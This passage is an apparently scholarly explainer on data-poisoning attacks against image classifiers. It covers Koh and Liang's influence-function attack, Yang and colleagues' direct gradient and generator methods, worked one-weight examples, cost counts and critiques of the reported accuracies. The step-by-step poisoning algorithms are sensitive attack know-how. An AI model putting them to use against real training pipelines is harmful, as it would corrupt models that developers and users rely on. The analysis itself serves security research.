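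That is good accuracy, given that the formula assumes a convex loss and finished training, and this network had neither. However, after each removal Koh and Liang continued training from the existing weights for 30,000 steps instead of starting again. The result supports the formula near one solution but does not show how well it predicts a fresh training run.

### An attack on frozen features

Koh and Liang mainly wanted to explain a model's predictions by tracing them back to individual training examples. They used the influence function, a tool from robust statistics that measures how a model would change if one training example counted slightly more. The version that measures the effect of altering an example is the attack gradient above, with a single test image in place of the validation set. They noted that this version is mathematically equivalent to the 2012 attack on SVMs.

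They tried it on Inception v3, a large image network that other researchers had already trained. They froze every layer except the last and trained that layer to tell dogs from fish, using 900 images of each. The model classified 591 of 600 test images correctly. For each of those 591, they looked for a small change to a training image that would make the retrained model misclassify the test image, while the training image kept its correct label. The attack changed every pixel value by a small step in the direction given by the sign of the gradient, retrained the last layer, and repeated this 100 times.

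| Training images altered, out of 1,800 | Test images flipped, out of 591 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 57% |
| 2 | 77% |
| 10 | all but one |

In another test, changing one training image flipped the model's predictions on 16 of 30 photographs of the first author's dog. The altered image contained both a dog and a fish, and the model's prediction for it was less certain than for any other training image. Examples with uncertain predictions have a high loss, so they strongly influence the weights.

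Koh and Liang kept every change so small that it would disappear when the pixel values were rounded to the 256 levels of an ordinary image file. This made the changes invisible, but it also meant that an attacker could not deliver the poisoned images as ordinary image files, because saving them would restore the originals.

The percentages do not measure how much the attacks lowered overall accuracy either. Each attack used its own poisoned training set and usually targeted a single test image, and Koh and Liang did not report how the attacks affected predictions on the other test images.

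The experiment is only partly an attack on a neural network, because only the last layer is trained. Training that layer amounts to logistic regression on a fixed list of features, about two thousand per image in Inception's case. That problem is convex, and its Hessian is small enough to invert directly. The frozen layers are a fixed function from pixels to features, which ordinary backpropagation can differentiate. If the developer trained every layer, the poison and the clean images would change the features too, and the difficulties of early stopping and multiple minima would return. Muñoz-González and colleagues made this objection and described their own attack as the first on a deep network "end-to-end", with all its layers in training. Still, many developers do train only the last layer of a pretrained network, and the frozen-feature attack is realistic against them.

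### What held researchers back

A lack of mathematical tools explains little of the delay. Hessian-vector products and conjugate gradients were both available by 1993, and Lu and colleagues later used the two to build an attack on fully trained networks. Muñoz-González and colleagues did rely on a newer method, back-gradient optimisation, which other researchers had developed in 2012 and 2015 to tune training settings. Better software also helped. Koh and Liang remarked that with programs such as TensorFlow and Theano, users only have to write down the loss, and the program computes the derivatives.

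Computing power was a more serious limit, mainly because the attacker has to retrain the model after each move of a poison point. Lu and colleagues later worked with 42,000 MNIST training images and a budget of 3%, or 1,260 poison points. If each point took 100 moves and each training run took one minute, optimising them one at a time would take almost three months. The method was infeasible for large networks. Liu, Xie and Srivastava noted in *Neural Trojans* (2017) that a single training run of a leading image network took a few weeks.

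But the computation needed for large attacks doesn't explain why nobody tried small ones. The best-known SVM results used one poisoned example and 100 training images, and a small network can train on 100 images in seconds. Even so, Muñoz-González and colleagues knew of no earlier poisoning attack on a learner with a non-convex loss.

They also observed that all earlier work had dealt with two-class problems, which were natural for SVMs and for spam and malware detection. This was hardly an obstacle to attacking neural networks, since a network can also sort two classes. Extending the attack to more classes requires only a loss function that handles them, and the derivation of the gradient stays the same.

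Lack of attention from researchers is probably the main reason for the delay. Poisoning research began in computer security, where, according to Cinà and colleagues, the early attacks used rules of thumb to mislead particular applications. *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a review of more than 80 papers, found that the first appeared in the mid-2000s but that wide study began only in the late 2010s. Researchers who did attack neural networks mostly altered the inputs to finished models, which requires only a first derivative and no retraining. In October 2017, Liu and colleagues could cite several attacks of that kind but only one method for poisoning a network, by Yang and colleagues.

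### The turn to single inputs and hidden triggers

Attacks on single inputs and attacks with hidden triggers also first appeared in 2017, and they soon drew most of the interest. *Towards Security Threats of Deep Learning Systems* (2019) examined 20 representative poisoning papers, half of which implanted backdoors. Work on defences became even more lopsided. Cinà and colleagues counted around fifty defences tested against small-patch image triggers, but none tested against accuracy-degrading attacks that solve the bilevel problem while keeping the labels correct. In the two main software libraries they reviewed, the ready-made accuracy-degrading attacks targeted SVMs and linear models, so a developer who wanted to test a neural network against such an attack would have had to write it.

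One likely reason for the shift is that it reduced the computation an attack needs. An attacker who stamps a fixed patch on some training images doesn't have to solve a bilevel problem or compute second derivatives. In *Neural Trojans*, the attacker is a dishonest vendor who trains the network on ordinary handwritten digits and a few unusual images that serve as triggers. The triggers worked more than 99% of the time.

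*Generating Potent Poisons and Backdoors from Scratch with Guided Diffusion* (2024) gives two further reasons. Attacks that reduce a modern network's accuracy often require changing a large share of the training data. Targeted and trigger attacks generally require changing less of it and are harder to notice.

Researchers still use simple accuracy-degrading attacks as a baseline, often on models other than neural networks. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) compares backdoors with plain label flips on logistic regression, a linear SVM and a random forest (a classifier made of many decision trees).

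## How does the direct gradient method poison a neural network?

In Yang and colleagues' direct gradient method, the attacker estimates the attack gradient by changing one pixel of the poison very slightly, letting a copy of the network take a training step on the result, and measuring how the loss on clean examples changes. Repeating this for every pixel shows which way to change each one. The method avoids solving the bilevel problem in full because it replaces a whole training run with a single weight update.

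### The loop

The attacker starts with an exact copy of the trained network, with weights $w$, and then proceeds as follows:

1. Pick an image from the training data and give it a wrong label. This is the first version of the poison, and its label stays fixed from here on.
2. Let the network take one training step on the poison alone, $w' = w - \alpha\,\nabla_w L_p(w)$.
3. Measure the loss of the updated network on a group of clean examples.
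4. Add a small amount $\Delta x$ to the poison's first pixel, repeat the training step from $w$, and measure the clean loss again. The change in loss divided by $\Delta x$ estimates the derivative for that pixel. Restore the pixel and do the same for each of the others.
5. Move every pixel by a fixed amount $\beta$, up if its estimated derivative is positive and down if it is negative.
6. Return to step 2 with the new poison and the original weights. Stop when the clean loss changes by less than a set threshold from one round to the next.

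Because step 5 uses only the sign of each estimate, a pixel with a large effect on the clean loss moves as far as one with a tiny effect. Yang and colleagues suggest a $\beta$ of 0.1, or a value that adapts as the attack proceeds. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a fixed 0.1 can turn a black pixel white in ten rounds. The weights go back to $w$ at the start of each round, so only the poison changes from one round to the next, and the harm does not build up.

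Step 4 differs from the printed algorithm, which starts the update on the nudged poison from $w'$, the weights that have already been updated once. Subtracting the loss from step 3 would then compare a network after two harmful updates with a network after one, so nearly every pixel would seem to raise the loss. The printed line is probably a mistake, because the derivation in the same paper starts each update from the original weights, as does Liu and colleagues' summary of the method in *Neural Trojans*.

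### The derivative behind it

Write $x$ for the poison's pixels and $L_c$ for the loss on the clean group. The poison affects $L_c$ only through the updated weights, so the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_x L_c(w') = \left(\frac{\partial w'}{\partial x}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_w L_c(w'), \qquad \frac{\partial w'}{\partial x} = -\alpha\,\frac{\partial^2 L_p}{\partial w\,\partial x}.$$

The original weights do not depend on the poison, so when $x$ changes, only the training step changes. The derivative of the updated weights with respect to $x$ is therefore the mixed second derivative of the loss, multiplied by $-\alpha$.

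Yang and colleagues wrote out the gradient of the clean loss layer by layer, as in ordinary backpropagation. For the mixed derivative, they used finite differences instead (the nudging in step 4). Their reason was that the derivatives of the poison's loss with respect to the weights and the pixels are "complex functions of each other". The two derivatives do depend on the same quantities, but that doesn't make them hard to differentiate again, as a network with one weight shows.

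Suppose the network multiplies its input by a weight $w = 1$, and the loss is half the squared error, $\tfrac12(wx - y)^2$. The poison has input 1 and label $-1$, and the learning rate $\alpha$ is 0.1. The clean group has one point, with input 1 and label 1, which the network fits perfectly before the attack.

The derivative of the poison's loss with respect to the weight is $(wx - y)x = 2$. The update therefore lowers the weight to $1 - 0.1 \times 2 = 0.8$, and the clean loss rises from 0 to $\tfrac12(0.8 - 1)^2 = 0.02$.

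For the exact attack gradient, the attacker needs two numbers. The clean loss has slope $0.8 - 1 = -0.2$ in the weight. The mixed second derivative is the derivative of $(wx-y)x$ in $x$, which is $2wx - y = 3$, so the updated weight changes by $-0.1 \times 3 = -0.3$ for each unit the poison moves. The product is

$$(-0.2)(-0.3) = 0.06.$$

The direct gradient method gives nearly the same number without the mixed derivative. A nudge of 0.1 moves the poison's input to 1.1, the update then lowers the weight to 0.769, and the clean loss becomes 0.0267. The estimate is the rise in loss divided by 0.1, or about 0.067. This is 11% too high because the clean loss curves upwards as the poison moves. A nudge of 0.01 lowers the estimate to about 0.061. Either estimate is accurate enough, because the attacker only needs the sign.

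*Automatic Differentiation in Machine Learning* (Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues, 2015) explains that rounding errors dominate the result if the nudge is very small. Nudging in both directions and taking the difference is more accurate (0.0603 in the example, with nudges of 0.1), but it takes almost twice as many measurements.

If the attacker continues, the input moves to 1.2, then 1.3, and the clean loss keeps rising because a larger input produces a larger training step. As with the linear SVM, the attack needs a limit to stop the poison from moving outwards forever. The printed algorithm has no step that keeps pixels within their permitted range, though an attack using real images needs one.

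### Counting the work

An MNIST image has 784 pixel values, and a CIFAR-10 image, which is a small colour photograph, has 3,072. Each time the attacker nudges one of these values, they must take a new training step on the poison and then run every example in the clean group through the updated network.

Each round moves the poison once and includes one measurement without a nudge. On MNIST with a group of 100, a round takes 785 training steps and 78,500 forward passes (calculations of the network's output for one example). On CIFAR-10 with a group of 1,000, it takes 3,073 training steps and about 3.1 million forward passes. With groups of 1,000, Yang and colleagues needed almost six minutes to finish one MNIST poison and almost an hour for one CIFAR-10 poison.

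Finite differences are usually slow for functions with many inputs. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) lists their main uses as checking that a gradient program is correct and handling functions with few inputs whose inner workings are unknown. For a test function of 50 variables, Baydin and colleagues found that computing the gradient by finite differences took about 29 times as long as evaluating the function. Reverse-mode automatic differentiation, the general form of backpropagation, took about twice as long as one evaluation, and that ratio hardly changed with the number of variables.

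The attacker in this paper knows every weight and can run backpropagation on anything. An attacker who could only update a network and measure its loss might have to use the slow method.

Such an attacker can use the shortcut described earlier, a Hessian-vector product adapted to the mixed derivative. It takes three gradient calculations per round. The first, on the poison at $w$, gives both the weight gradient that determines $w'$ and the pixel gradient. The second, on the clean group at $w'$, gives the vector $v = \nabla_w L_c(w')$. The third gives the poison's pixel gradient at $w + hv$. Subtracting the first pixel gradient from this one, dividing by $h$ and multiplying by $-\alpha$ gives the attack gradient for every pixel at once.

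In the one-weight example, $v$ is $-0.2$ and the poison's gradient in its input, $(wx - y)w$, is 2. Moving the weight by $0.1v$ takes it to 0.98, where the input gradient is 1.9404. The estimate is

$$-0.1 \times \frac{1.9404 - 2}{0.1} = 0.0596,$$

close to the exact 0.06. There is still a nudge in this calculation, but it is one nudge to all the weights together, where the direct gradient method needs 784 nudges to single pixels.

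With a group of 100, the procedure takes 102 single-example gradients per round. If each gradient takes as much computation as three forward passes, the upper end of the range that Baydin and colleagues give as typical, the direct gradient method does about 260 times as much work per round as this procedure on MNIST, and about 1,000 times as much on CIFAR-10. The ratio barely depends on the group size, because both methods process the whole group. Actual running times would differ from these counts, since a graphics card does many small calculations in parallel.

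Liu, Simonyan and Yang (2018) soon used the same shortcut on large networks in *DARTS*, a method for designing networks automatically. They optimized numbers describing a network's structure instead of a poisoner's pixels, and they too replaced full training with one weight update. Their chain rule contains the same kind of product, a mixed second derivative times the gradient of a validation loss. They computed it from two gradients, taken after moving the current weights a distance of 0.01 in opposite directions, and found this accurate enough in all their experiments.

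The nudge is unnecessary if the software can differentiate twice. *Layer-Specific Prompt Fusion Discovery via Differentiable Search in Vision Foundation Models* (2026) describes the exact version, which multiplies the gradient in the weights by a fixed vector, sums the results into a single number, and backpropagates from that number. For the one-weight poison, the number is $-0.2(x^2 + x)$. Its derivative at $x = 1$ is $-0.6$, and multiplying by $-\alpha$ gives exactly 0.06.

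According to *Lower Bounds and Accelerated Algorithms for Bilevel Optimization* (2021), such products usually take two to five times as much computation as a gradient. Timings on ICLR Blogposts for products with the ordinary Hessian fall in the same range. On three large networks, a product took two to three times as long as a gradient in the JAX software library, and on two of them four to five times as long in PyTorch.

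So the bottleneck was the estimator that Yang and colleagues chose. Their own remedy was to train a generator, and Zhao and colleagues describe the paper's attack as generative.

### Starting points and group sizes

On their MNIST network, Yang and colleagues injected one poison per attack, which started as either a real image with a wrong label or random noise with an arbitrary label. Relabelled images worked much better, raising the clean loss and lowering the accuracy faster than noise did.

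A likely reason is that a relabelled image starts with a high loss. The trained network classifies most 5s correctly, so a 5 labelled as a 6 produces a large error and a large training step. Noise may not start with a high loss, because the network might happen to give it the output that matches its label. In the extreme case, such as an input of $-1$ in the one-weight network, the output would already match the label $-1$, so the weight would not move and the attack gradient would be zero.

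The relabelled image alone lowers accuracy to about 70%, and the later rounds of optimisation lower it further, to about 10%.

A network that gave every image the same label would also score about 10%. One large training step on an image labelled 6 tends to raise the output for 6 on other images, so the attack may have worked largely by pushing the network towards labelling every image as the same digit. This is a guess, because Yang and colleagues report the overall accuracy but not which digits the network confused.

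They used 100 clean examples as the standard group and tried 10 and 1,000 for comparison. Larger groups gave steadier curves, as one would expect, because a random draw of ten digits misses three or four of the ten classes on average, and harm to those classes doesn't count towards the attacker's objective. When the poison started from noise, larger groups also led to a lower final accuracy. When it started from relabelled images, the final accuracies for the three sizes were within a percentage point of each other, so the extra clean examples helped the attacker very little on this network.

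### What the poisons look like

An image of a 5 labelled as a 6 still looked like a 5 when the attack stopped. Noise labelled as a 6 turned into a fuzzy image close to a 6. This surprised Yang and colleagues, who had expected the finished poison to look very different from the digit in its label. They suggested that an image does the most harm when it has a similar structure to a normal example but very different features.

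The 5 is easier to explain. A training step shrinks as the network's output approaches the poison's label, so the 5 would lose most of its effect if it turned into a clear 6. By the same argument, the network cannot have confidently classified the fuzzy 6 as a 6, however it looked to a person. These are a few selected images judged by eye, so they are weak evidence.

In the SVM attack of Biggio and colleagues, the poisons did drift towards the digit in the false label. This drift weakens the attack less than it would against a neural network, because an error support vector has the same dual variable, $C$, however far it violates the margin. A poison can therefore come to resemble the digit in its false label without losing weight in the solution, provided it stays inside the margin.

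Two later experiments with other kinds of attack found a similar difference between networks and simpler models. Muñoz-González and colleagues could not tell their poisons for a convolutional network from the starting images by eye, but their poisons for logistic regression had visibly changed. They thought the shape of the network's decision function might explain the difference. Lu and colleagues saw the same contrast and suggested that their poisons for neural networks may have looked normal because their attack was too limited to produce very strong ones.

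### What the attacker must know and control

To use the direct gradient method, the attacker must know the target network's exact weights and the size of its training step, because every measurement begins by updating a copy of the network. If the network trains on anything else before it receives the poison, its weights will differ from those in the simulation, and the poison may no longer be the best one.

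The attacker must also control the label. The method keeps one wrong label fixed and adjusts only the pixels.

The 10% figure depends most on the assumption of a single update step, and in particular on the size of that step. Yang and colleagues don't give the learning rate for the update on the poisoned data. In the one-weight example, cutting the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.01 reduces the clean loss after the update from 0.02 to 0.0002.

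In *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data*, Pang, Yang and colleagues (2021) trained a much larger network on CIFAR-10 and then let it take one ordinary step on a batch of 100 images, all slightly altered to do harm. Accuracy fell from 83.38% to 80.85%. On MNIST, one poisoned update of normal size left accuracy at 98.27%. When they multiplied the loss by 20, which lengthens the step in proportion, accuracy fell to 84.09%, and at 50 times it fell to 31.93%. Their attacks differ from the direct gradient method in several ways, including how faint the changes to the images are, so the numbers don't transfer directly. But they make it hard to attribute a collapse after one update to the poison alone.

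Yang and colleagues measured the damage straight after the update and did not run a longer test, so their results also leave open how long it lasts. *Let the Neurons Die* (2026) tested 200 synthetic poisons, made by a different method, on MNIST networks over five passes through the training data, and found that accuracy was still substantially reduced at the end.

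## How does a learned generator speed this up, and what damage does it give up?

The direct gradient method spends nearly all its time adjusting individual pixels. To avoid this, Yang and colleagues, in the same 2017 paper, trained a second neural network, the *generator*, to output the poison, and adjusted its weights after each attempt. Each round then takes one training step of the target model instead of hundreds or thousands.

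The generator reportedly produced poisons up to 239 times faster than the direct method, but they reduced accuracy slightly less. That figure comes from the setting where the direct method is slowest. At equal damage, the generator is about 20 times faster on CIFAR-10 and barely faster on MNIST.

### Autoencoders and adversarial networks

The generator is an *autoencoder*, a network trained to reproduce its own input. Usually at least one middle layer is much narrower than the input, so the network has to compress each image and then rebuild it. For MNIST, the layers have 784, 200, 200 and 784 units, so each 784-pixel image is reduced to 200 numbers. Including biases, this generator has 354,784 weights, about seven times as many as the classifier it attacks. For CIFAR-10, Yang and colleagues used a deeper autoencoder with six fully connected layers. Autoencoders are still used for poisoning;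 *Efficient Bilevel Optimization with KFAC-Based Hypergradients*, for example, uses a convolutional one on CIFAR-10.

After ordinary training, an autoencoder returns a near copy of whatever image it receives. A small change to its weights changes many pixels of the output together, so the attacker can use the autoencoder as the generator and search for a poison by adjusting its weights instead of the pixels.

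The second idea comes from *generative adversarial networks* (GANs), introduced in 2014. A GAN trains two networks against each other. The generator $G$ turns random noise $z$ into an artificial example, and the discriminator $D$ estimates the probability that an example is genuine. Their shared objective is

$$\min_G \max_D\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\log D(x)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\log\big(1 - D(G(z))\big)\big].$$

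The discriminator learns to give genuine examples a high probability and artificial ones a low probability, while the generator learns to raise the probability the discriminator gives to artificial examples. Because an artificial example is an input to the discriminator, backpropagation gives the derivative of the discriminator's output with respect to each pixel of that example. The generator needs only this first derivative to improve.

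In their poisoning attack, Yang and colleagues call the target model the discriminator, but it classifies digits or photographs rather than judging whether an example is genuine. It also doesn't improve from round to round, because the attacker resets its weights each time. Nothing in the objective keeps the poison looking like real data. In *Poisoning Attacks with Generative Adversarial Nets*, Muñoz-González, Pfitzner and colleagues (2019) called the method more scalable than attacks that solve the bilevel problem, but criticised it for giving the attacker no control over how detectable the poisons are.

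A poisoning attack computes its loss on clean examples, so the poison affects the loss only by changing the target's weights. This is the most important mathematical difference from a GAN, where the artificial example goes straight into the discriminator.

### The loop

The attacker knows the target's exact weights and chooses the poison's label, as in the direct gradient method. The preparation consists of training a copy of the target, training the autoencoder, and giving a real image a wrong label. The attack then repeats these steps:

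1. Let the target take one training step on the current poison, starting from its original weights.
2. Run the clean group through the updated target. Record the total loss, and compute the gradient of that loss in the pixels of the clean images.
3. Weight this gradient by how much the clean loss has changed since the previous round.
4. Use the weighted gradient to update the generator.
5. Pass the poison through the updated generator to get the next poison.

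The loop ends when the clean loss rises by less than a set threshold from one round to the next.

Yang and colleagues describe the weighting as a reward: the change in loss shows whether the last update was a good one, and a bad update is punished. They explain this in words, so more than one formula would fit. The simplest is a product,

$$r_t \sum_i \nabla_{x_i} L_i(w'), \qquad r_t = L_c(t) - L_c(t-1),$$

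where $x_i$ is a clean image, $L_i$ is the loss on it, $L_c$ is the total loss on the clean group and $w'$ stands for the target's weights after the poisoned step.

The printed stopping rule fits poorly with the idea of punishment. A fall in the loss also counts as a rise smaller than the threshold, so an attacker who followed the rule literally would stop at the first bad update. The direct gradient method avoids this by comparing the absolute size of the change with the threshold.

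On MNIST, the final poisons resembled those of the direct method. On CIFAR-10, an image of a bird labelled as a cat became a pattern that Yang and colleagues found hard to identify.

### Is the second derivative "implicitly calculated"?

Yang and colleagues argued that the generator avoids the slow, pixel-by-pixel estimate of the mixed second derivative. The method takes a first derivative in the target and then another in the generator, so "the second partial derivative is implicitly calculated".

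That doesn't follow. A second derivative is the derivative of a first derivative. Here the two first derivatives belong to different functions, and the chain rule multiplies them.

Write $\phi$ for the generator's weights and $x$ for the poison it outputs. The gradient that would make the poison more harmful is

$$\nabla_\phi L_c(w') = \left(\frac{\partial x}{\partial \phi}\right)^{\!\top}\left(\frac{\partial w'}{\partial x}\right)^{\!\top}\nabla_w L_c(w').$$

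The first factor is easy to compute by backpropagation through the generator. The product of the other two is the attack gradient, and the middle factor, $\partial w'/\partial x$, contains the mixed second derivative.

The generative method replaces the attack gradient with a different quantity, the weighted gradient with respect to the clean images. This gradient describes how to alter a *clean* image so that the updated target does worse on it, which is useful for evasion attacks. The substitution is possible only because a clean image and a poison have the same number of pixels.

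The one-weight network from the direct method's example shows the difference. It starts with weight 1, and the poison has input 1 and label $-1$. One training step lowers the weight to 0.8, and the attack gradient is 0.06, so the attacker should raise the poison's input. That calculation used one clean point, with input 1 and label 1. A point with input $-1$ and label $-1$ fits the original network equally well and has the same loss after the attack.

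| Clean group | Gradient in the clean inputs | Attack gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Input 1, label 1 | −0.16 | 0.06 |
| Input −1, label −1 | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| Both points | 0 | 0.12 |

For the first point, the gradient with respect to the clean input is $(0.8 - 1) \times 0.8 = -0.16$, which has the wrong sign. Replacing the point with its mirror image reverses that sign but doesn't change the attack gradient. With both points in the group, the two clean-input gradients cancel, so the generator receives no signal even though the attack gradient has doubled. Real images don't come in mirrored pairs, so the cancellation would rarely be exact. But the example shows that no fixed rule, such as flipping the sign, can turn one gradient into the other.

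The reward does not fix this. A change in loss can guide a search without derivatives if the attacker repeats the last move when the loss rises and reverses it when the loss falls. But the generative method multiplies the reward by the clean-input gradient, which has no necessary connection with the last move. If only the first clean point is used, the product lowers the poison's input after every success and raises it after every failure, regardless of the direction of the last move.

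Yet the method lowered accuracy well below what the relabelled starting image achieved. The generator may have produced a series of varied images with the wrong label, some more harmful than the first, with Yang and colleagues reporting the lowest accuracy reached. Or their program may have differed from the printed algorithm. It would help to have a comparison that made the same number of random changes to the generator and kept the most harmful poison, but this is missing.

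Later generators can use the correct derivative. *Learning to Confuse* (Feng, Cai and Zhou, 2019) differentiates the clean loss through the victim's training step, so the gradient includes the mixed second derivative.

### The measured times and accuracies

Yang and colleagues compared the two methods on a GeForce GTX 1080 graphics card, starting from relabelled images and injecting one poison per attack. Before poisoning, the target models were 96.82% accurate on MNIST and 71.20% accurate on CIFAR-10. The times below are averages for one poison, the accuracies are the lowest the target reached, and the losses are the highest average losses on the clean group.

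| Data set | Group size | Method | Time (s) | Accuracy (%) | Loss | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,000 | Generator | 3.88 ± 0.68 | 16.59 | 13.67 | 89.14× |
| | | Direct | 345.85 ± 10.50 | 8.84 | 13.32 | |
| MNIST | 100 | Generator | 3.41 ± 0.98 | 17.03 | 12.37 | 10.61× |
| | | Direct | 36.18 ± 3.13 | 9.64 | 12.97 | |
| MNIST | 10 | Generator | 3.84 ± 0.60 | 16.41 | 14.75 | 1.09× |
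| | | Direct | 4.18 ± 0.91 | 9.67 | 15.39 | |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | Generator | 14.40 ± 1.14 | 20.74 | 7.34 | 239.38× |
| | | Direct | 3,447.8 ± 83.55 | 20.51 | 4.37 | |
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | Generator | 11.69 ± 1.46 | 20.88 | 5.73 | 49.67× |
| | | Direct | 580.70 ± 17.44 | 20.91 | 4.45 | |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | Generator | 12.56 ± 0.77 | 23.40 | 5.54 | 20.67× |
| | | Direct | 259.60 ± 6.56 | 20.81 | 5.48 | |

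On MNIST, the generator gives up 6.7 to 7.8 points of accuracy damage, depending on the group size. On CIFAR-10, it gives up 2.6 points with a group of 10 and almost nothing with the larger groups.

One of the MNIST accuracies for a group of 10 may be a misprint. The original table gives their ratio as 0.62, but 9.67 divided by 16.41 is 0.59. Changing either accuracy to match the printed ratio would move it by less than one percentage point, too little to affect the comparison.

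A 2022 survey, *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence*, overstates the damage from both methods. It reports "91.1% of accuracy degradation" for the direct method and about 83.4% for the generator, but those figures are 100 minus the accuracy that remained after the attack. The target started at 96.82% accuracy, so the direct method lowered it by 88.0 points and the generator by 80.2. The same mistake on CIFAR-10 would inflate the damage far more, from about 51 points to 79, because that target started at only 71.20%.

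The attacker is trying to raise the loss, and the poisoned MNIST networks reached losses between 12 and 15. A classifier that gave each of ten labels the same probability would have a cross-entropy loss of about 2.3. If Yang and colleagues used cross-entropy, one of the two loss functions they mention, the poisoned networks were very confident in wrong answers.

On CIFAR-10, with a group of 1,000, the generator raised the loss to 7.34 and the direct method raised it only to 4.37, though the accuracies were almost the same. This is the generator's best result, and it is hard to explain if the gradient points in an arbitrary direction. The printed algorithm sets no limit on the generator's output, so the generator may have produced pixel values outside the normal range, and larger inputs tend to cause larger training steps.

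### The speed-up at equal damage

The speed-up depends heavily on the group size, which the attacker chooses. On MNIST, the direct method's time grows almost in proportion to group size, from 4 seconds to 346. On CIFAR-10, its time is roughly four minutes plus a little over three seconds for each clean example. The generator's time barely changes because it runs the group through the target once per round rather than once per pixel.

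Larger groups of clean examples add little to the direct method's damage. On CIFAR-10, going from 10 examples to 1,000 lowered the final accuracy from 20.81% to 20.51% and took 13 times as long. An attacker who cared about time would use the small group. The 239-fold figure compares the generator with a direct attack that takes almost an hour, when one that takes four minutes and twenty seconds would do nearly as much damage.

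For a fair comparison on CIFAR-10, take the fastest direct attack, which reached 20.81%. The generator reached 20.88% in 11.69 seconds with a group of 100, and 20.74% in 14.40 seconds with a group of 1,000. It was therefore 22 times as fast for very slightly less damage, or 18 times as fast for very slightly more. (At the direct method's own group size of 10, it was 21 times as fast but did 2.6 points less damage.)

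On MNIST the generator never matched the direct method's damage, so their speeds have to be compared at the generator's level of damage, an accuracy of about 16%. With a group of 10, the direct method took 4.18 seconds to bring the accuracy down to 9.67%, so it must have reached or passed 16% within that time. The generator's fastest result took 3.41 seconds, so its speed advantage at equal damage is at most a factor of 1.2. Both times vary enough to hide a difference of that size.

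The contrast between the data sets led Yang and colleagues to expect the generator to do better against larger networks. They attributed its poorer result on MNIST to the small network and data set, on which accuracy fell too quickly for the generative method. The timings support part of this, because the direct method needs one training step for every input value and so its speed disadvantage grows with image size. The evidence on damage is weaker, because it comes from two small networks that differ in architecture, data and starting accuracy. The two generators also had different designs, and a generator that compresses every digit to 200 numbers may be unable to produce the most harmful one.

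Both methods might be slower than the Hessian-vector shortcut, which on CIFAR-10 takes roughly a thousandth of the direct method's computation per round. The generator needs about as much computation per round as the shortcut, since it also requires gradients on the whole clean group and has to be updated itself. Yang and colleagues did not time an attack using the shortcut, and fixed overhead on a graphics card can outweigh differences in arithmetic. But the generator's 20-fold speedup is relative to the direct method, which is slower than it needs to be.

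### Pretraining and the number of poisons

The times in the table probably don't include training the autoencoder. Yang and colleagues list this training as preparation and describe the pretrained generator as something the attacker already has. They define the reported time as the average for generating one poison, and give no separate time for pretraining.

If pretraining takes $P$ seconds, and one poison takes $t_d$ seconds with the direct method and $t_g$ with the generator, the generator has paid for itself after

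$$n = \frac{P}{t_d - t_g}$$

poisons. Suppose $P$ is ten minutes. On CIFAR-10, the generator saves about 247 seconds per poison even when both methods use groups of 10, so it pays off with the third poison. With groups of 1,000 it pays off with the first. On MNIST, it takes 2 poisons with groups of 1,000 and 19 with groups of 100. With groups of 10, however, the saving is a third of a second, and the attacker would need about 1,765 poisons to recover the ten minutes, all of them less harmful than those of the direct method.

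An attacker who already has a suitable autoencoder does not need to pretrain one. The same pretrained network can also be the starting point for many poisons.

In this experiment, the generator speeds up the search for each poison, but the loop apparently has to run again for every one. A finished generator that could turn any image into a poison would need much less time than the 3 to 14 seconds reported, because one pass through an autoencoder of this size takes far less than a second. Yang and colleagues do not test whether a generator trained for one poison produces good poisons from other images.

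The saving would still be valuable for a large attack. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so a budget of 1% means 500 poisons. At the measured speeds with groups of 1,000, the generator would produce them in two hours and the direct method in 20 days. With groups of 10, the direct method would need 36 hours. These estimates don't show how much harm the 500 poisons would do together, because both methods optimise each poison as though it were the only one.

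### Why the damage looks so large

On MNIST, the direct method reduced accuracy to chance level, about 10%, at every group size. A stronger poison may do little further damage once a network is guessing, so the direct method's seven-point lead over the generator could understate the difference between them.

A network can score below chance if it is wrong in a systematic way. Feng and colleagues reduced an MNIST classifier's accuracy to 0.25% by training it on images that all carried small changes. A network that gave every image the same label would score closer to chance. The standard MNIST test set contains 958 sixes among 10,000 images, so always answering "6" would score 9.58%. Two of the direct method's results, 9.64% and 9.67%, are very close to this. Yang and colleagues used 6 as the false label in their illustrated example, though they don't say which labels produced the figures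 in the table.

Chance accuracy, which is 10% on both data sets, also affects comparisons between them. The CIFAR-10 target could lose only about 61 points before reaching that level, and the MNIST target could lose about 87. The generator removed 50 points on CIFAR-10 and 80 on MNIST, but the difference is smaller as a share of the possible loss, at 82% and 92%.

The single-update setting is the more important reason these effects are so large. In *Towards Class-Oriented Poisoning Attacks Against Neural Networks*, Zhao and Lao (2020) tested the direct gradient method by further training a CIFAR-10 network with 81.05% accuracy on a single poison, with no clean data. They kept the learning rate close to its value at the end of normal training to avoid large shifts in the weights. After 50 epochs, the direct method had raised the error by only about 8 points.

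They also tried a lower learning rate and trained on many copies of the same poison. The error under the direct method was 23.4% with one copy, 22.9% with 100 and 22.6% with 500. Copying a poison adds no new information, and the average gradient of 500 identical examples is the same as the gradient of one.

A different poison did much more harm in the same setting. Zhao and Lao's own attack strengthens an image's true features, weakens those of the false label, and then trains the network on the false label. It raised the CIFAR-10 error from 20% to about 70% within 20 epochs. So a small learning rate doesn't make single-poison training harmless, but it does remove most of the effect that the direct method had in 2017. (Zhao and Lao list that paper's accuracy loss on MNIST as about 80%, which is the generator's result. The direct method's was 88 points.)

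Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024) showed in *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* that a single training step can do great harm even when most of its data is clean. They trained a small network on a two-class problem with 1,000 points, where the label depends on whether exactly one of two coordinates exceeds 0.5. They then took one more training step on the clean data plus copies of one mislabelled point. When the copies made up 10% of the data, the most damaging point reduced accuracy to near the level of guessing. They cautioned that this problem may be unusually fragile, because flipping labels can have an outsized effect on it.

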